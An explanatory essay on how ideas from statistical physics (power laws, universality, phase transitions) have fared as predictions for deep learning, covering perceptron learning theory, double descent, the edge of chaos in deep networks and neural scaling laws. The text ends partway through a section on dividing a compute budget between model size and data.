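# Power laws, universality and phase transitions: how expectations from statistical physics fared in deep learning

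## What physicists mean by power laws, universality and phase transitions

Statistical physics derives the behaviour of matter in bulk from the behaviour of its atoms. A litre of water holds more than 10^25 molecules, too many to follow one by one, but a few averages such as temperature, pressure and density are enough to tell whether the water will freeze or boil. For several decades physicists have applied the same methods to neural networks, the programs behind modern artificial intelligence, because a network is also a system of many simple interacting parts. Interest grew when measurements on networks showed patterns that physicists thought they recognised. The error of language models falls along smooth curves as the models grow (neural scaling laws), some small networks suddenly succeed on unseen examples long after they have fitted their training examples (grokking), and larger models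 have abilities that smaller ones lack (emergent abilities). Researchers disagree about whether physics can be used to predict any of these patterns or only to name them, and much of the disagreement depends on what the physical terms mean.

### Training a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes an input, such as a stretch of text, passes it through layers of simple arithmetic and returns an output, such as a probability for each word that might come next. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four components that characterise such a system: the architecture (the form of the function), the data, the task and the learning rule.

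The loss is a number that measures how badly a network does its task. For a language model, it is the average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the error on that token is −log p. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step follows the rule θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ(t) is the set of all the weights after t steps, L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. A network can also lower its training loss by memorising, so researchers judge it by its loss on text it has not seen, which is usually what "loss" means when used alone.

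Every weight and every update in a neural network can be measured. Simon and colleagues conclude that complexity is the obstacle to a theory, because the equations are known but are far too numerous to follow. Physicists have the same problem with a gas, and the same remedy applies, which is to look for laws that connect averages instead of tracking the individual parts. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) compare weights to the microscopic variables of a material, loss to energy, and the randomness of the training steps to temperature. They caution that the loss is not strictly a physical energy and that training noise is unlike heat, because its strength differs from one direction to another and changes with the weights. A network in training therefore need not settle into thermal equilibrium, which the standard calculations for magnets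 and fluids assume.

### Power laws and exponents

A power law is a relation of the form y = a·x^(−α), where α is the exponent. Taking logarithms gives log y = log a − α·log x, so a power law is a straight line of slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. Multiplying x by a factor b multiplies y by b^(−α), whatever the value of x. Physicists call this property being scale-free, and Newman proves in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that only power laws have it. Human heights have a typical scale, and the tallest man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. The largest American city is at least 150,000 times the size of the smallest town, because city populations have no such scale.

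Formulas for the loss of a network usually add a constant. As a function of the amount of training data D,

L(D) = E + a·D^(−α).

Here E is the irreducible loss, the level that the loss approaches as model size and data grow without limit. It is above zero because text is not perfectly predictable. The remaining term is the reducible loss. The formula assumes a model large enough that only a shortage of data keeps the loss above E.

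If the exponent is 0.1, halving the reducible part of the loss requires increasing the data by a factor k with k^(−0.1) = 1/2, so k = 2^10 = 1,024. A hypothetical model with an irreducible loss of 2.0 that reaches a loss of 3.0 after a billion tokens would need about a trillion tokens to reach 2.5 and about a quadrillion to reach 2.25. Doubling the data removes only 7 per cent of the reducible part. Halving the reducible part would take four times as much data with an exponent of 0.5, and about a million times as much with 0.05. Small differences in the exponent therefore make very large differences in the data required, so a theory that could predict the exponent would be useful.

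Fitting a straight line to data on logarithmic scales can give the wrong exponent. Newman generated a million random numbers from a power-law distribution with exponent 2.5, fitted a straight line to their logarithmic histogram, and got 2.26 with a stated error of 0.02. A better estimator gave 2.500 for the same numbers. Sethna (2022), in *Power laws in physics*, describes a worse case from his own group's work on avalanches in a model magnet. The data fell on a good straight line with the wrong slope, and the group needed a simulation of a billion sites to find the error.

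### Phase transitions and crossovers

In a phase transition, the aggregate state of a system changes abruptly as an experimenter varies a quantity called the control parameter. The order parameter is a measured quantity that takes clearly different values on the two sides of the transition. When water boils, the control parameter is temperature and the order parameter is density, which drops suddenly from that of liquid to that of steam. Physicists call such a jump a first-order transition. In a continuous transition, the order parameter changes without a jump. For example, as a magnet warms without an external field, its magnetization shrinks steadily and reaches zero at a definite temperature, where the curve has a sharp corner. This point is called a critical point. Water also has a critical point, where the difference in density between liquid and steam vanishes after narrowing along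 the boiling line as pressure rises.

Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, works through the simplest calculation that gives such a corner. It uses the Ising model, a grid of "spins" that each point up (+1) or down (−1), with lower energy when neighbours agree. The mean-field approximation replaces the neighbours of each spin by their average, m. With no external field, m must then satisfy

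m = tanh(m·T_c/T),

where T is the temperature and T_c a constant set by the strength of the coupling. Above T_c the only solution is m = 0. Below it two more appear, equal in size and opposite in sign, and the magnet settles into one of them. Just below T_c, the approximation tanh x ≈ x − x³/3 turns the equation into m² ≈ 3(1 − T/T_c). The magnetization grows as the square root of the distance from the critical temperature, so a single equation yields both a sharp onset and a power law, with exponent 1/2. (Physicists drop the minus sign for a quantity that grows.)

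Strictly, no finite magnet has such a corner. Statistical physics derives every average from a sum over all configurations of the system. Each configuration contributes a smooth exponential term, and a finite sum of smooth terms is smooth, so only an infinite sum can produce a jump or a corner. Physicists were slow to accept this. Kadanoff recounts that Hendrik Kramers, who chaired a 1937 meeting, held a vote there on whether the sum could account for a sharp transition.

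In a block of N spins so cold that all of them point the same way, a weak field h, measured in units of the temperature, produces an average magnetization of tanh(N·h). This curve is smooth for any finite N, but its slope at zero field is N, so it becomes a jump as N goes to infinity. The curve is already steep for 400 spins, and for 10^23 no laboratory test could distinguish it from a jump. Kadanoff's *Theories of Matter* (2010) accordingly describes natural phase transitions as very sharp in appearance but slightly rounded.

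A crossover is a steep change that stays smooth however large the system is. Ernst Ising's solution of his model for a single line of spins is an example. The formula, given in *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (2017), implies that the magnetization of an endless chain has slope e^(2K) at zero field, where K is the coupling divided by the temperature, so the slope is 403 at K = 3. The curve for the block of 400 spins is about equally steep, so one curve from each system would not be enough to tell them apart. But the block's curve turns into a jump as the block grows, while the chain is already infinite and its slope stays at 403.

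A steep curve measured at a single system size is therefore no evidence of a phase transition. Physicists instead use finite-size scaling, in which they repeat the measurement at several sizes and see how the curve sharpens. Near a continuous transition, they can apply a stricter check called scaling collapse, in which the curves from all sizes should coincide after the axes are rescaled by suitable powers of the system's size. Sethna recommends scaling collapse over fitting a straight line to data from a single size. For a neural network, researchers must first decide what counts as size, since the number of weights and the number of training examples are both candidates.

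### Universality and the renormalization group

The square root in the mean-field result is wrong for real magnets. The exact exponent for the Ising model on a flat grid is 1/8, and in three dimensions the exponent is close to 0.326. Physicists were surprised by how many materials share the three-dimensional value. In a fluid near its critical point, the density gap between liquid and vapour corresponds to the magnetization. Pelissetto and Vicari (2002), in *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, collected measured exponents, including 0.324 and 0.327 for this gap and 0.325 and 0.331 for magnets with a single preferred axis. They summarized the calculations for the Ising model as 0.3265. One fluid experiment in their table is an exception, with an exponent of 0.341 and an error of only 0.002. The exponents that Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024) computed in *Bootstrapping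 the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* imply 0.32642, close to the earlier calculated value.

Systems that differ in detail but share their exponents form a universality class. A system's class depends on its number of dimensions, the symmetry of its order parameter and the range of its forces, but not on its chemistry. Materials in the same class can still have different critical temperatures, so universality does not determine where a transition occurs. It therefore would not help a forecaster predict the size at which a network would acquire some ability, because that size corresponds to the location of a transition.

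*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) shows why microscopic details matter little at large scales, starting with particles that hop along a line. At each step a particle stays put or jumps up to three places left or right, and each of these seven outcomes has its own probability. After one step, one can estimate all seven probabilities from the positions of many particles. After many steps, each position is the sum of many jumps, and the particles spread into a bell curve that depends on little besides their number, average drift and rate of spreading. Other details of the seven probabilities add only corrections that shrink with each further step.

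They then did the same with an Ising magnet described by 13 parameters, on a grid of 64 by 64 spins at its critical point. They looked at only half of the spins, in a checkerboard pattern, then at half of those, and so on, each time measuring how well the remaining spins revealed each combination of parameters. Two combinations, the external field and the distance from the critical temperature, remained as easy to infer as before, while the influence of the others shrank at each round.

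The renormalization group makes this zooming out systematic. A physicist averages over the finest detail, rescales the result to the original size, and calculates how the parameters have changed. Parameters whose influence grows are called relevant, and those whose influence fades are called irrelevant. Two materials that differ only in irrelevant parameters look the same at large enough scales, so they have the same exponents. It is much less clear what zooming out would mean for a neural network. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) draws an analogy between renormalization and a simplification late in training, when the network divides its input space into fewer regions. It leaves open whether renormalization plays an active role there.

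### Power laws without a critical point

Newman uses a grid of squares, each coloured with probability p, to explain why physicists associate power laws with critical points. When p is small, the coloured squares form small clusters, and when p is large, one cluster spans the grid. The change happens at the critical point, p = 0.5927, where the average cluster size on an infinite grid becomes infinite. There, the clusters have no typical size and the pattern looks the same after zooming out. The cluster sizes must then follow a power law, because no other distribution has that property.

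Observing a power law does not show that a system is at a critical point. The power law appears only when p has almost exactly the right value, and Newman thinks it unlikely that real systems would happen to be at such a point, although some may drive themselves there (self-organized criticality). He thinks most observed power laws have other origins. For example, a random walker's chance of first returning to its starting point after t steps falls as t^(−3/2), and groups that gain members in proportion to the members they already have, such as cities, end up with power-law sizes. *Complex Systems* (2011) reports the prevailing view that a single theory of all power laws probably does not exist.

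Most of these examples describe how often each size occurs, whereas a neural scaling law relates two measured quantities, such as loss and data, so the examples do not carry over directly. But power laws between two quantities can also arise without a critical point. For example, the typical error of an average of n noisy readings falls as n^(−1/2), a result from elementary statistics. Huang and Deng write that the regularity of neural scaling laws invites comparison with near-critical behaviour, and that the mechanism is still under investigation.

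### Prediction and redescription

Physicists expect three things of large neural networks, based on statistical physics. The loss should fall as a smooth power law when model size, data or computation grows. The exponents, and perhaps other properties, should not depend on small design details. Some aggregate quantities should change sharply when a control parameter passes a critical value.

Any of these can be a prediction or a redescription. A redescription fits a physical formula or name to a result already known and makes no further claim that could fail. To tell the two apart, we can ask whether someone made the claim before the data came in, whether it gave a number, and whether it could have failed. Kadanoff's account of helium includes a claim that passes all three tests. In the nineteenth century Johannes van der Waals had found an equation that is the same for most simple fluids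 when pressure, temperature and density are measured relative to their critical values. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes used data from higher temperatures and pressures to extrapolate how helium would behave when much colder, and designed the apparatus that first liquefied it. The design would have failed if the extrapolation had been badly wrong.

A theory can predict the right exponent and still have the wrong mechanism. In the 1920s the statistician Udny Yule modelled how biological genera gain species. His formula gives an exponent of about 2.5 for the distribution of genus sizes in flowering plants, which matches the measured value of 2.5 ± 0.1. But Newman calls the agreement most likely fortuitous, since no species ever dies out in Yule's model. Universality makes such accidents more likely because, as McKenzie (2025) points out in *Emergence*, a theory with the wrong parts can still agree with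 experiment when many details do not matter.

Someone who fits a power law to small models and correctly forecasts the loss of a larger one has made a real prediction, but may have needed only the fit to do so. Physics contributed to the forecast only if it supplied the curve's form or exponent before the fit.

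## What physicists calculated before the era of large models

By 1990 physicists had calculated how the error of simple neural networks falls as the networks see more examples. This was about thirty years before researchers measured scaling laws in large language models, so the calculations cannot be redescriptions of those measurements. But they concern single-layer networks that learn from random inputs, and it is not obvious how much of them applies to large models. From 2016 physicists also published calculations about untrained deep networks.

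### The teacher and the student

A perceptron is a one-layer network that multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds the products, and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. In the standard calculation, one perceptron (the teacher) has fixed weights and labels P random inputs. Another perceptron (the student) must find weights that reproduce those labels. The generalization error ε is the probability that the two give different outputs for a new random input. A perfect student always exists, because the teacher is itself a perceptron.

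Physicists let the number of weights N and the number of examples P grow together, holding the ratio α = P/N fixed. The ratio α is the control parameter, the error ε is the order parameter, and the limit of infinite N corresponds to an infinitely large magnet. In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) explain that the ratio matters because reducing the error by a given amount generally requires a number of examples proportional to the number of weights.

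Two opposing effects determine the error, and Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, work them out for perceptrons whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Suppose that a student differs from the teacher in a fraction p of its weights. Its error is proportional to the angle between the two sets of weights, which gives ε = (1/π)·arccos(1 − 2p). There are about e^(N·H(p)) such students, where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is an entropy, the logarithm of the number of possibilities per weight. Each of them agrees with the teacher on all P examples with probability (1 − ε)^P. The average number of these students that fit every example is therefore about

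exp( N·[ H(p) + α·ln(1 − ε) ] ).

Poor students far outnumber good ones, but each new example eliminates a larger share of them. For example, students with 15 per cent of their weights wrong misclassify about a quarter of all inputs, which gives H = 0.42 and ln(1 − ε) = −0.29. At α = 1 the bracket is +0.13, so with N = 1,000 weights about e^131 of these students still fit the data. At α = 1.5 the bracket is −0.015, and the expected number is less than one millionth. Because N multiplies the bracket, the drop from many such students to almost none becomes abrupt as N goes to infinity.

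Students with about 15 per cent of their weights wrong are the last to disappear, at α = 1.448. Nearly perfect students disappear earlier because there are so few of them. When the fraction p of wrong weights is small, the error shrinks only as the square root of p, while the entropy shrinks almost as fast as p. The upper bound on the error therefore drops from about 0.25 straight to zero.

The true jump comes earlier, at α = 1.245, according to replica calculations. The formula above gives the average number of surviving students, and a few unusual training sets that leave enormous numbers of survivors can dominate that average. The replica method instead averages the logarithm of the number, which describes a typical training set. Haussler and colleagues caution that the method exchanges the order of two limits without rigorous justification. They also report that a computer enumeration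 of all possible students, for up to 32 weights, is consistent with 1.245.

Mathematicians soon confirmed part of the result. Baum and Lyuu (1991), in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, credit the discovery to Gardner and Derrida, to Györgyi, and to Sompolinsky and colleagues. They proved that with 2.0821 random examples per weight, the probability that any student other than a copy of the teacher fits the data goes to zero as N grows. Their numerical results suggested that 1.5 would be enough. This proof, like the bound of 1.448, guarantees perfect generalization above a certain α but does not show that the error falls suddenly, because a bound on the error can jump even if the error itself doesn't.

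The jump disappears if the weights can vary continuously, because some students are then arbitrarily close to the teacher. The volume of weight settings with an error below ε shrinks as ε^N when ε is small, and the examples reduce it by a further factor of about e^(−αNε). The product is largest where ln ε − αε is largest, which is at ε = 1/α, so doubling the number of examples halves the error. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung derived this inverse law in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990) for networks whose training error is a smooth function of continuous weights.

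By 1990, physicists had published a power law in the amount of data with an exponent of 1, much larger than the exponents later measured for language models. Their calculation did not cover how the loss changes on real text as both the model and the dataset grow.

Whether learning is gradual or sudden can depend on the rule being learned as well as on the network. Haussler and colleagues show this with rules that output yes only if every variable in a chosen subset of N yes/no variables is "on". If the correct output is always yes, each random example rules out about half of the remaining variables, so about 20 examples are enough for a million variables. The bound on the error stays at its maximum until then, and then drops to zero. If the correct output is always no, the bound falls slowly, roughly as 1/α, even though the class of possible rules and the distribution of inputs are the same.

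Even when the theory predicts a jump, training may not find the perfect student. Sompolinsky and colleagues found that for intermediate numbers of examples, the perfect solution coexists with a metastable spin-glass state. A spin glass is a magnet with random, conflicting couplings, and it can stay for a very long time in a state that does not have the lowest energy. Training can get stuck in a poor solution in the same way.

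### The linear perceptron and double descent

In 1990 Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, solved a simpler model in which one can follow the whole course of training. Their student and teacher output the weighted sum itself instead of its sign. Let v be the teacher's weights minus the student's. Each example pulls the student towards the teacher along the direction of its input, so v obeys

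dv/dt = −A·v,

where A is the matrix of correlations between the training inputs. Along each eigenvector of A (a direction that the matrix stretches by a fixed factor, the eigenvalue λ), the difference shrinks as e^(−λt).

When α is below 1, there are fewer examples than weights, and a fraction 1 − α of the directions have an eigenvalue of zero. The student learns nothing along those directions. If it starts with all weights at zero, its squared error, scaled to start at 1, falls to 1 − α and stays there. When α is above 1, the examples cover every direction and the error goes to zero. The final error therefore has a corner at α = 1, as in a continuous phase transition.

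Krogh and Hertz remark that this transition falls at α = 1 simply because N examples then give N equations for N unknown weights. That can be found without physics, but physics added a description of how learning behaves near the transition. For random inputs and large N, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is (1 − √α)², so the learning time grows as (1 − √α)^(−2). In the model's units it is 1 at α = 4, 100 at α = 1.21 and about 10,000 at α = 1.02. Exactly at α = 1, the error falls as t^(−1/2), a power law in training time. Magnets also settle slowly near their critical temperature, which physicists call critical slowing down.

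Noise also does the most harm at α = 1. Krogh and Hertz added random disturbances to the weights during training. The examples only weakly correct the weights along directions with small eigenvalues, so the disturbances build up there. The extra error grows as 1/(√α − 1) as α falls towards 1, a tenfold increase from α = 1.21 to α = 1.02. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, keeps the learning time from diverging. With a decay rate of 0.2, the learning time never exceeds 5 and the sharp transition disappears.

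Machine-learning researchers encountered this effect again almost thirty years later. According to textbooks, adding parameters to a model first lowers its error on new data and then raises it, as the model begins to fit chance patterns in the training set. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) showed that the error can fall again once the model has enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, and named this curve double descent. With a fixed number of examples, adding parameters lowers α. In linear regression, the peak between the two descents occurs where the number of parameters equals the number of examples (α = 1).

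Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, pointed out that physicists had described the peak long before. In 1989 Vallet and colleagues produced it in experiments with artificial data. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved, for large N, that the error falls as soon as α moves away from 1 in either direction. Both groups used the minimum-norm solution, which gives no weight to directions that the examples do not cover. In 2000 Robert Duin found similar curves on real data by varying the number of input features. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) recounts that Belkin's group had speculated about why double descent was absent from the earlier literature. It also shows double descent in a linear model and in ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network.

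Before the later experiments, physicists had made a testable prediction of where the peak would appear in linear models. Their early papers did not show that it would appear in other kinds of model. Loog and colleagues acknowledge that Belkin's group went well beyond this work by finding the peak in two-layer networks and in random forests, which combine many decision trees. The peak also depends on the learning method. Opper's group and others calculated that there is no peak for a perceptron that keeps the largest possible margin between its two classes, and experiments with a closely related method also showed no peak.

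### Order and chaos in untrained networks

A deep network can learn only if information about its input survives through all its layers. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), Poole, Lahiri and colleagues calculated when this happens in networks with random weights. Each unit in their networks takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies an S-shaped function φ such as tanh. The weights leading out of a layer of N units have variance σ_w²/N, and the biases have variance σ_b².

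In a very wide network, each of these sums has many random terms and follows a bell curve, so its variance q is enough to describe it. The calculation replaces the individual units of a layer with their average, just as the mean-field calculation for a magnet replaces neighbouring spins with their average. The variance usually settles at a fixed value q* within about four layers.

Poole and colleagues then followed two inputs through the same network and tracked the correlation c between their sums. Identical inputs have c = 1 in every layer. If the inputs differ slightly, each layer multiplies the small quantity 1 − c by

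χ₁ = σ_w² · E[ φ′(√q*·z)² ],

where φ′ is the slope of φ, z is a standard Gaussian random number and E denotes an average over z. When χ₁ is below 1, the two signals become more alike in each layer, and a deep enough network gives almost the same output for every input. This is the ordered phase. When χ₁ is above 1, even nearly identical inputs drift apart, which is the chaotic phase. The boundary at χ₁ = 1 is known as the edge of chaos. For tanh units with σ_b = 0.3, it lies at a weight variance σ_w² of about 1.95.

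*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) used this to predict that networks much deeper than a depth scale ξ would be impossible to train. In the ordered phase, the correlation's distance from its limit shrinks as e^(−l/ξ) over l layers, where ξ = −1/ln χ₁. This depth scale is about 9.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.9, about 100 for χ₁ = 0.99, and infinite at the edge of chaos. The gradients, which determine how each weight changes during training, pass back through the same layers, and their squared size also changes by a factor of χ₁ per layer. After a hundred layers, it has shrunk to about 0.00003 of its original value if χ₁ is 0.9, or grown about 14,000-fold if χ₁ is 1.1.

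Schoenholz and colleagues tested this on networks of 10 to 300 layers, using handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The networks were trainable up to a depth of about 6ξ on both datasets and with two training algorithms. The theory provided the shape of the boundary, but the group found the factor of 6 by experiment and could not explain it.

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so two identical inputs pass through slightly different networks and do not stay identical. The theory also predicted that any amount of dropout would destroy the critical point and keep the depth scale finite, much as an external field rounds off the transition of a magnet. In the experiments, switching off only 1 per cent of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

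In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018), Xiao, Bahri and colleagues extended the theory to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. They trained networks with 10,000 layers, without the residual connections (shortcuts around layers) and batch normalization (rescaling of signals) that very deep networks had previously needed. The critical variance alone was not enough. A 4,000-layer network with Gaussian weights at that variance was still below 60 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits after 90,000 training steps. With orthogonal weights, which preserve the length of a signal, the same architecture reached 95 per cent after 10,000 steps.

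The theory correctly predicted which networks could be trained, but not how well they would do on new data. Xiao and colleagues found that test performance stopped improving after tens or hundreds of layers. The 10,000-layer network reached 82 per cent accuracy on the photographs, whereas a 50-layer network that kept more of the image resolution reached 89.9 per cent. The researchers concluded that residual connections and batch normalization probably do more than make training possible.

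All these calculations assume infinitely wide layers, and physicists disagreed about the correction for real widths. Some calculations found no shift in the edge of chaos, whereas simulations found it at a larger weight variance. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, traces the disagreement to the difference between an average network and a typical one. If each layer multiplies a distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average over many networks does not change, but in most networks the distance falls by 1 per cent every two layers. (The two values for the perceptron, 1.448 and 1.245, differ for the same kind of reason.)

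For a typical tanh network with σ_b² = 0.05, Caesar calculated that the critical weight variance rises by about 8/N. At a width of N = 64, this is a shift of 0.12, and simulations gave 0.14. This small shift matters in deep networks: after passing back through 96 layers of width 64, the median squared gradient falls to 0.08 of its original value at the infinite-width edge, but only to 0.83 at the corrected edge. Caesar also trained networks of this width on small image datasets. Setting the initial weights by the corrected rule gave slightly higher accuracy than the common rules with their default settings in shallow networks, and a large gain in deep ones, where most of the common rules failed.

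### Absorbing states and their exponents

A critical point should share its exponents with critical points in other systems. In *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023, revised 2025), Tamai, Okubo and colleagues looked for such exponents at the edge of chaos. An absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave, as when an epidemic has no infected people left. In a network, two signals that become identical in one layer remain identical in all later layers, so depth corresponds to time.

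Their order parameter is ρ = 1 − c, which vanishes in the ordered phase. Near the edge of chaos, an infinitely wide network approximately obeys

dρ/dl = τρ − κρ²,

where τ measures the distance from the critical point and κ depends on the activation function φ and the variances. If τ is positive, ρ settles at τ/κ, so it grows as the first power of the distance. The depth scale is 1/|τ|, which also has an exponent of 1 apart from the sign. These are the mean-field exponents for absorbing transitions. Tamai and colleagues found that the curves for several activation functions fell on a single curve after rescaling, except in the first few layers. ReLU, a popular function with a kink at zero, has different exponents.

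At the critical point τ is zero, and the solution approaches ρ = 1/(κl). For tanh with σ_b = 0.3, κ is about 0.23, so ρ is about 0.04 after 100 layers for most pairs of inputs, whether they were initially fairly similar or very different. A network at the edge of chaos therefore also loses information about its inputs, but as a power law instead of an exponential. Tamai and colleagues conclude that the network learns slowly if the product of κ and the total depth is too small, and generalizes badly if it is too large. In their analysis, a deep network must be at the critical point to generalize best, but that alone is not sufficient.

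Convolutional networks were a harder test, because each unit connects only to nearby ones. Tamai and colleagues argued that with a limited number of channels (parallel sets of units in each layer), these networks should belong to the universality class of directed percolation, a standard model of spreading with a preferred direction, such as water seeping down through porous rock. The order-parameter exponent for this class is about 0.276 in one spatial dimension and 0.58 in two, instead of 1. With these values, the curves for different weight variances collapsed reasonably well onto one another.

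The group took the exponents from earlier work on percolation instead of fitting them to the networks, which makes this better evidence than a straight line on logarithmic axes. But they chose the critical weight variance that gave the best collapse, and the one-dimensional curves deviated from the collapse close to the transition. They also suggested a testable relation for how far a network departs from the infinite-width theory. The ratio of depth to width determines this in a fully connected network, but the exponents imply that in a one-dimensional convolutional network the depth should be divided by the width to the power 1.58.

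These exponents describe how differences between inputs spread through a network with random weights, not how fast a trained network's loss falls with more data.

### Random inputs, simple rules and equilibrium

The perceptron calculations assume that the inputs are random and unstructured. Haussler and colleagues list the need to know the distribution of inputs as a disadvantage of their theory, and nobody can write down that distribution for text or photographs. Real tasks are learnable because they have structure. Roberts points out in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) that there are about 10^154 ways to give one of two labels to every black-and-white image of nine pixels. If every labelling were equally likely, a network could do no better than memorise. A theory that leaves out the structure of the data may therefore omit what sets the exponent for real tasks.

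Most of the sharp results also assume that the student can reproduce the rule exactly. Seung and colleagues found that when it cannot, their simpler approximations generally predict the wrong shape for the learning curve. That case is more relevant to language models, since none can predict every next token. Viering and Loog (2021) reviewed learning curves from many methods in *The Shape of Learning Curves*. They found many power laws and exponentials, but also cases where more data made performance worse, and concluded that no universal model exists.

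The perceptron theories also assume that training has reached equilibrium. In Seung and colleagues' framework, the probability of ending at a given set of weights depends only on its training error and a temperature. The noise in actual training need not produce such a distribution, as the previous section explained. Physicists also compared the losses of deep networks to the energies of spin glasses and concluded that poor local minima should be rare. Huang and Deng note that this work relied on assumptions, such as the independence of the variables, that remain unverified for practical networks.

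Interest in the older theory revived after Zhang and colleagues showed that modern networks can fit randomly labelled data perfectly, which standard bounds on generalization did not explain. Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, argued that the statistical mechanics of the 1980s and 1990s already contained the explanation. They described a deep network by two control parameters, an effective load (the amount of useful data relative to the model's complexity) and an effective temperature. In their account, adding noise to the labels lowers the load, which can move a network from a phase of good generalization to one of poor generalization. Stopping training early raises the temperature, which can bring the network back.

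This account mostly redescribes observations that Zhang's group had already published. Its phase diagram is a sketch without numerical boundaries, and Martin and Mahoney left quantitative results to future work. They have a point about the older theory, which allowed for sudden changes in generalization when the common bounds suggested only gradual improvement. But their model does not predict the level of label noise at which a particular network would fail.

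Physicists' later accounts of their own field should be used as evidence with similar care. In a 2021 essay, the physicist Roberts explains the success of physics by sparsity, meaning that a good theory has far fewer parameters than the number of experiments it describes. He expects that looking for simple descriptions and constantly checking them against experiment will also work for neural networks, and he calls on other theoretical physicists to join in. The essay shows what one physicist thought worth trying after scaling laws for language models were already in print, so it is not evidence that physicists had expected those laws.

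## How network loss falls with size, data and compute

Engineers began to extrapolate the error of networks on real data soon after physicists had worked out their theories of the perceptron. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, wanted to save computer time at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where training one network on a full set of 60,000 handwritten digits took three weeks. They trained networks on smaller sets of l digits and described the errors by

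test error = a + b/l^α, training error = a − b/l^α.

As the number of training examples l grows, the test error falls towards a, and the training error rises towards it because a larger set is harder to fit. The sum of the two errors is 2a and their difference is 2b/l^α. On logarithmic axes, the sum is a flat line whose height gives the limiting error a, and the difference is a straight line whose slope, −α, gives the exponent.

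Cortes and colleagues applied this to a modified version of LeNet, an early network for reading digits. They used results from three training sets of up to 12,000 digits to predict that the modified network would make less than half as many errors as the original when trained on all 60,000. The measured error after the full training agreed well with the prediction.

Cortes and colleagues justified their formula with statistical physics calculations by Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, which supported a power-law decay of training and test errors to a common value, with an exponent between 1/2 and 1. They still had to fit the exponent for each task to data. They also found that harder tasks had smaller exponents, which no theory of the time explained.

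### From digits to language models

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured such curves on a much larger scale at the technology company Baidu, using about 50 years of processor time. For each task, they trained networks on subsets of the data, each about twice as large as the one before, with the largest 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. For each subset, they searched for the network size that did best, so that having too few weights would not hide the effect of more data. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents.

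| Task | Quantity measured | Exponent | Increase in data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | loss | 0.066 | 39,000-fold |
| Predicting characters | loss | 0.094 | 1,600-fold |
| Translation | share of wrong tokens | 0.128 | 220-fold |
| Speech recognition | share of wrong characters | 0.299 | 10-fold |
| Image recognition | correct label not the first guess | 0.309 | 9-fold |
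| Image recognition | correct label not in the first five guesses | 0.488 | 4-fold |

All the tasks gave power laws, as theory had suggested, but most of the exponents were far below the theoretical values of 1/2 or 1. Hestness and colleagues called these low exponents unexplained. The two rows for images come from the same networks, so the exponent depends on the measure of error as well as the task. For word prediction, the group compared three networks of two designs. The better designs lowered the whole curve, but the exponents agreed to within about 1 per cent.

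Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, then varied model size as well as data at OpenAI. They studied transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The training text came from web pages and ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Where only one resource was in short supply, the loss fell as

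L ∝ N^(−0.076), L ∝ D^(−0.095) or L ∝ C^(−0.050),

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the amount of computation, divided in the best way between the two. Doubling the number of parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5 per cent. The trend in N held over six orders of magnitude and the trend in C over eight, but the trend in D covered little more than two.

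Researchers had fitted these laws to data, and nobody had derived them from physics. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of the laws. They likened them to the ideal gas law and hoped someone would find the "statistical mechanics" beneath this "thermodynamics". Simon and colleagues group neural scaling laws with Kepler's and Boyle's laws, as simple rules found by measurement.

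The formulas of Kaplan and colleagues include no irreducible loss, so they cannot hold indefinitely. The group pointed this out and also found that two of its laws contradict each other at large scales. Under its advice on how to allocate computation, the training data would grow so slowly that the predicted loss would eventually fall below the lowest loss the data law predicts for that much data. The two laws cross at about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, although this estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. The advice turned out to be wrong for models much smaller than that.

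### Dividing a budget between size and data

Training a transformer takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND operations in total, and a developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. The compute-optimal split gives the lowest loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. By this result, a developer with 1,000 times the computation should make the model 155 times as large but use only 6.5 times as much text.

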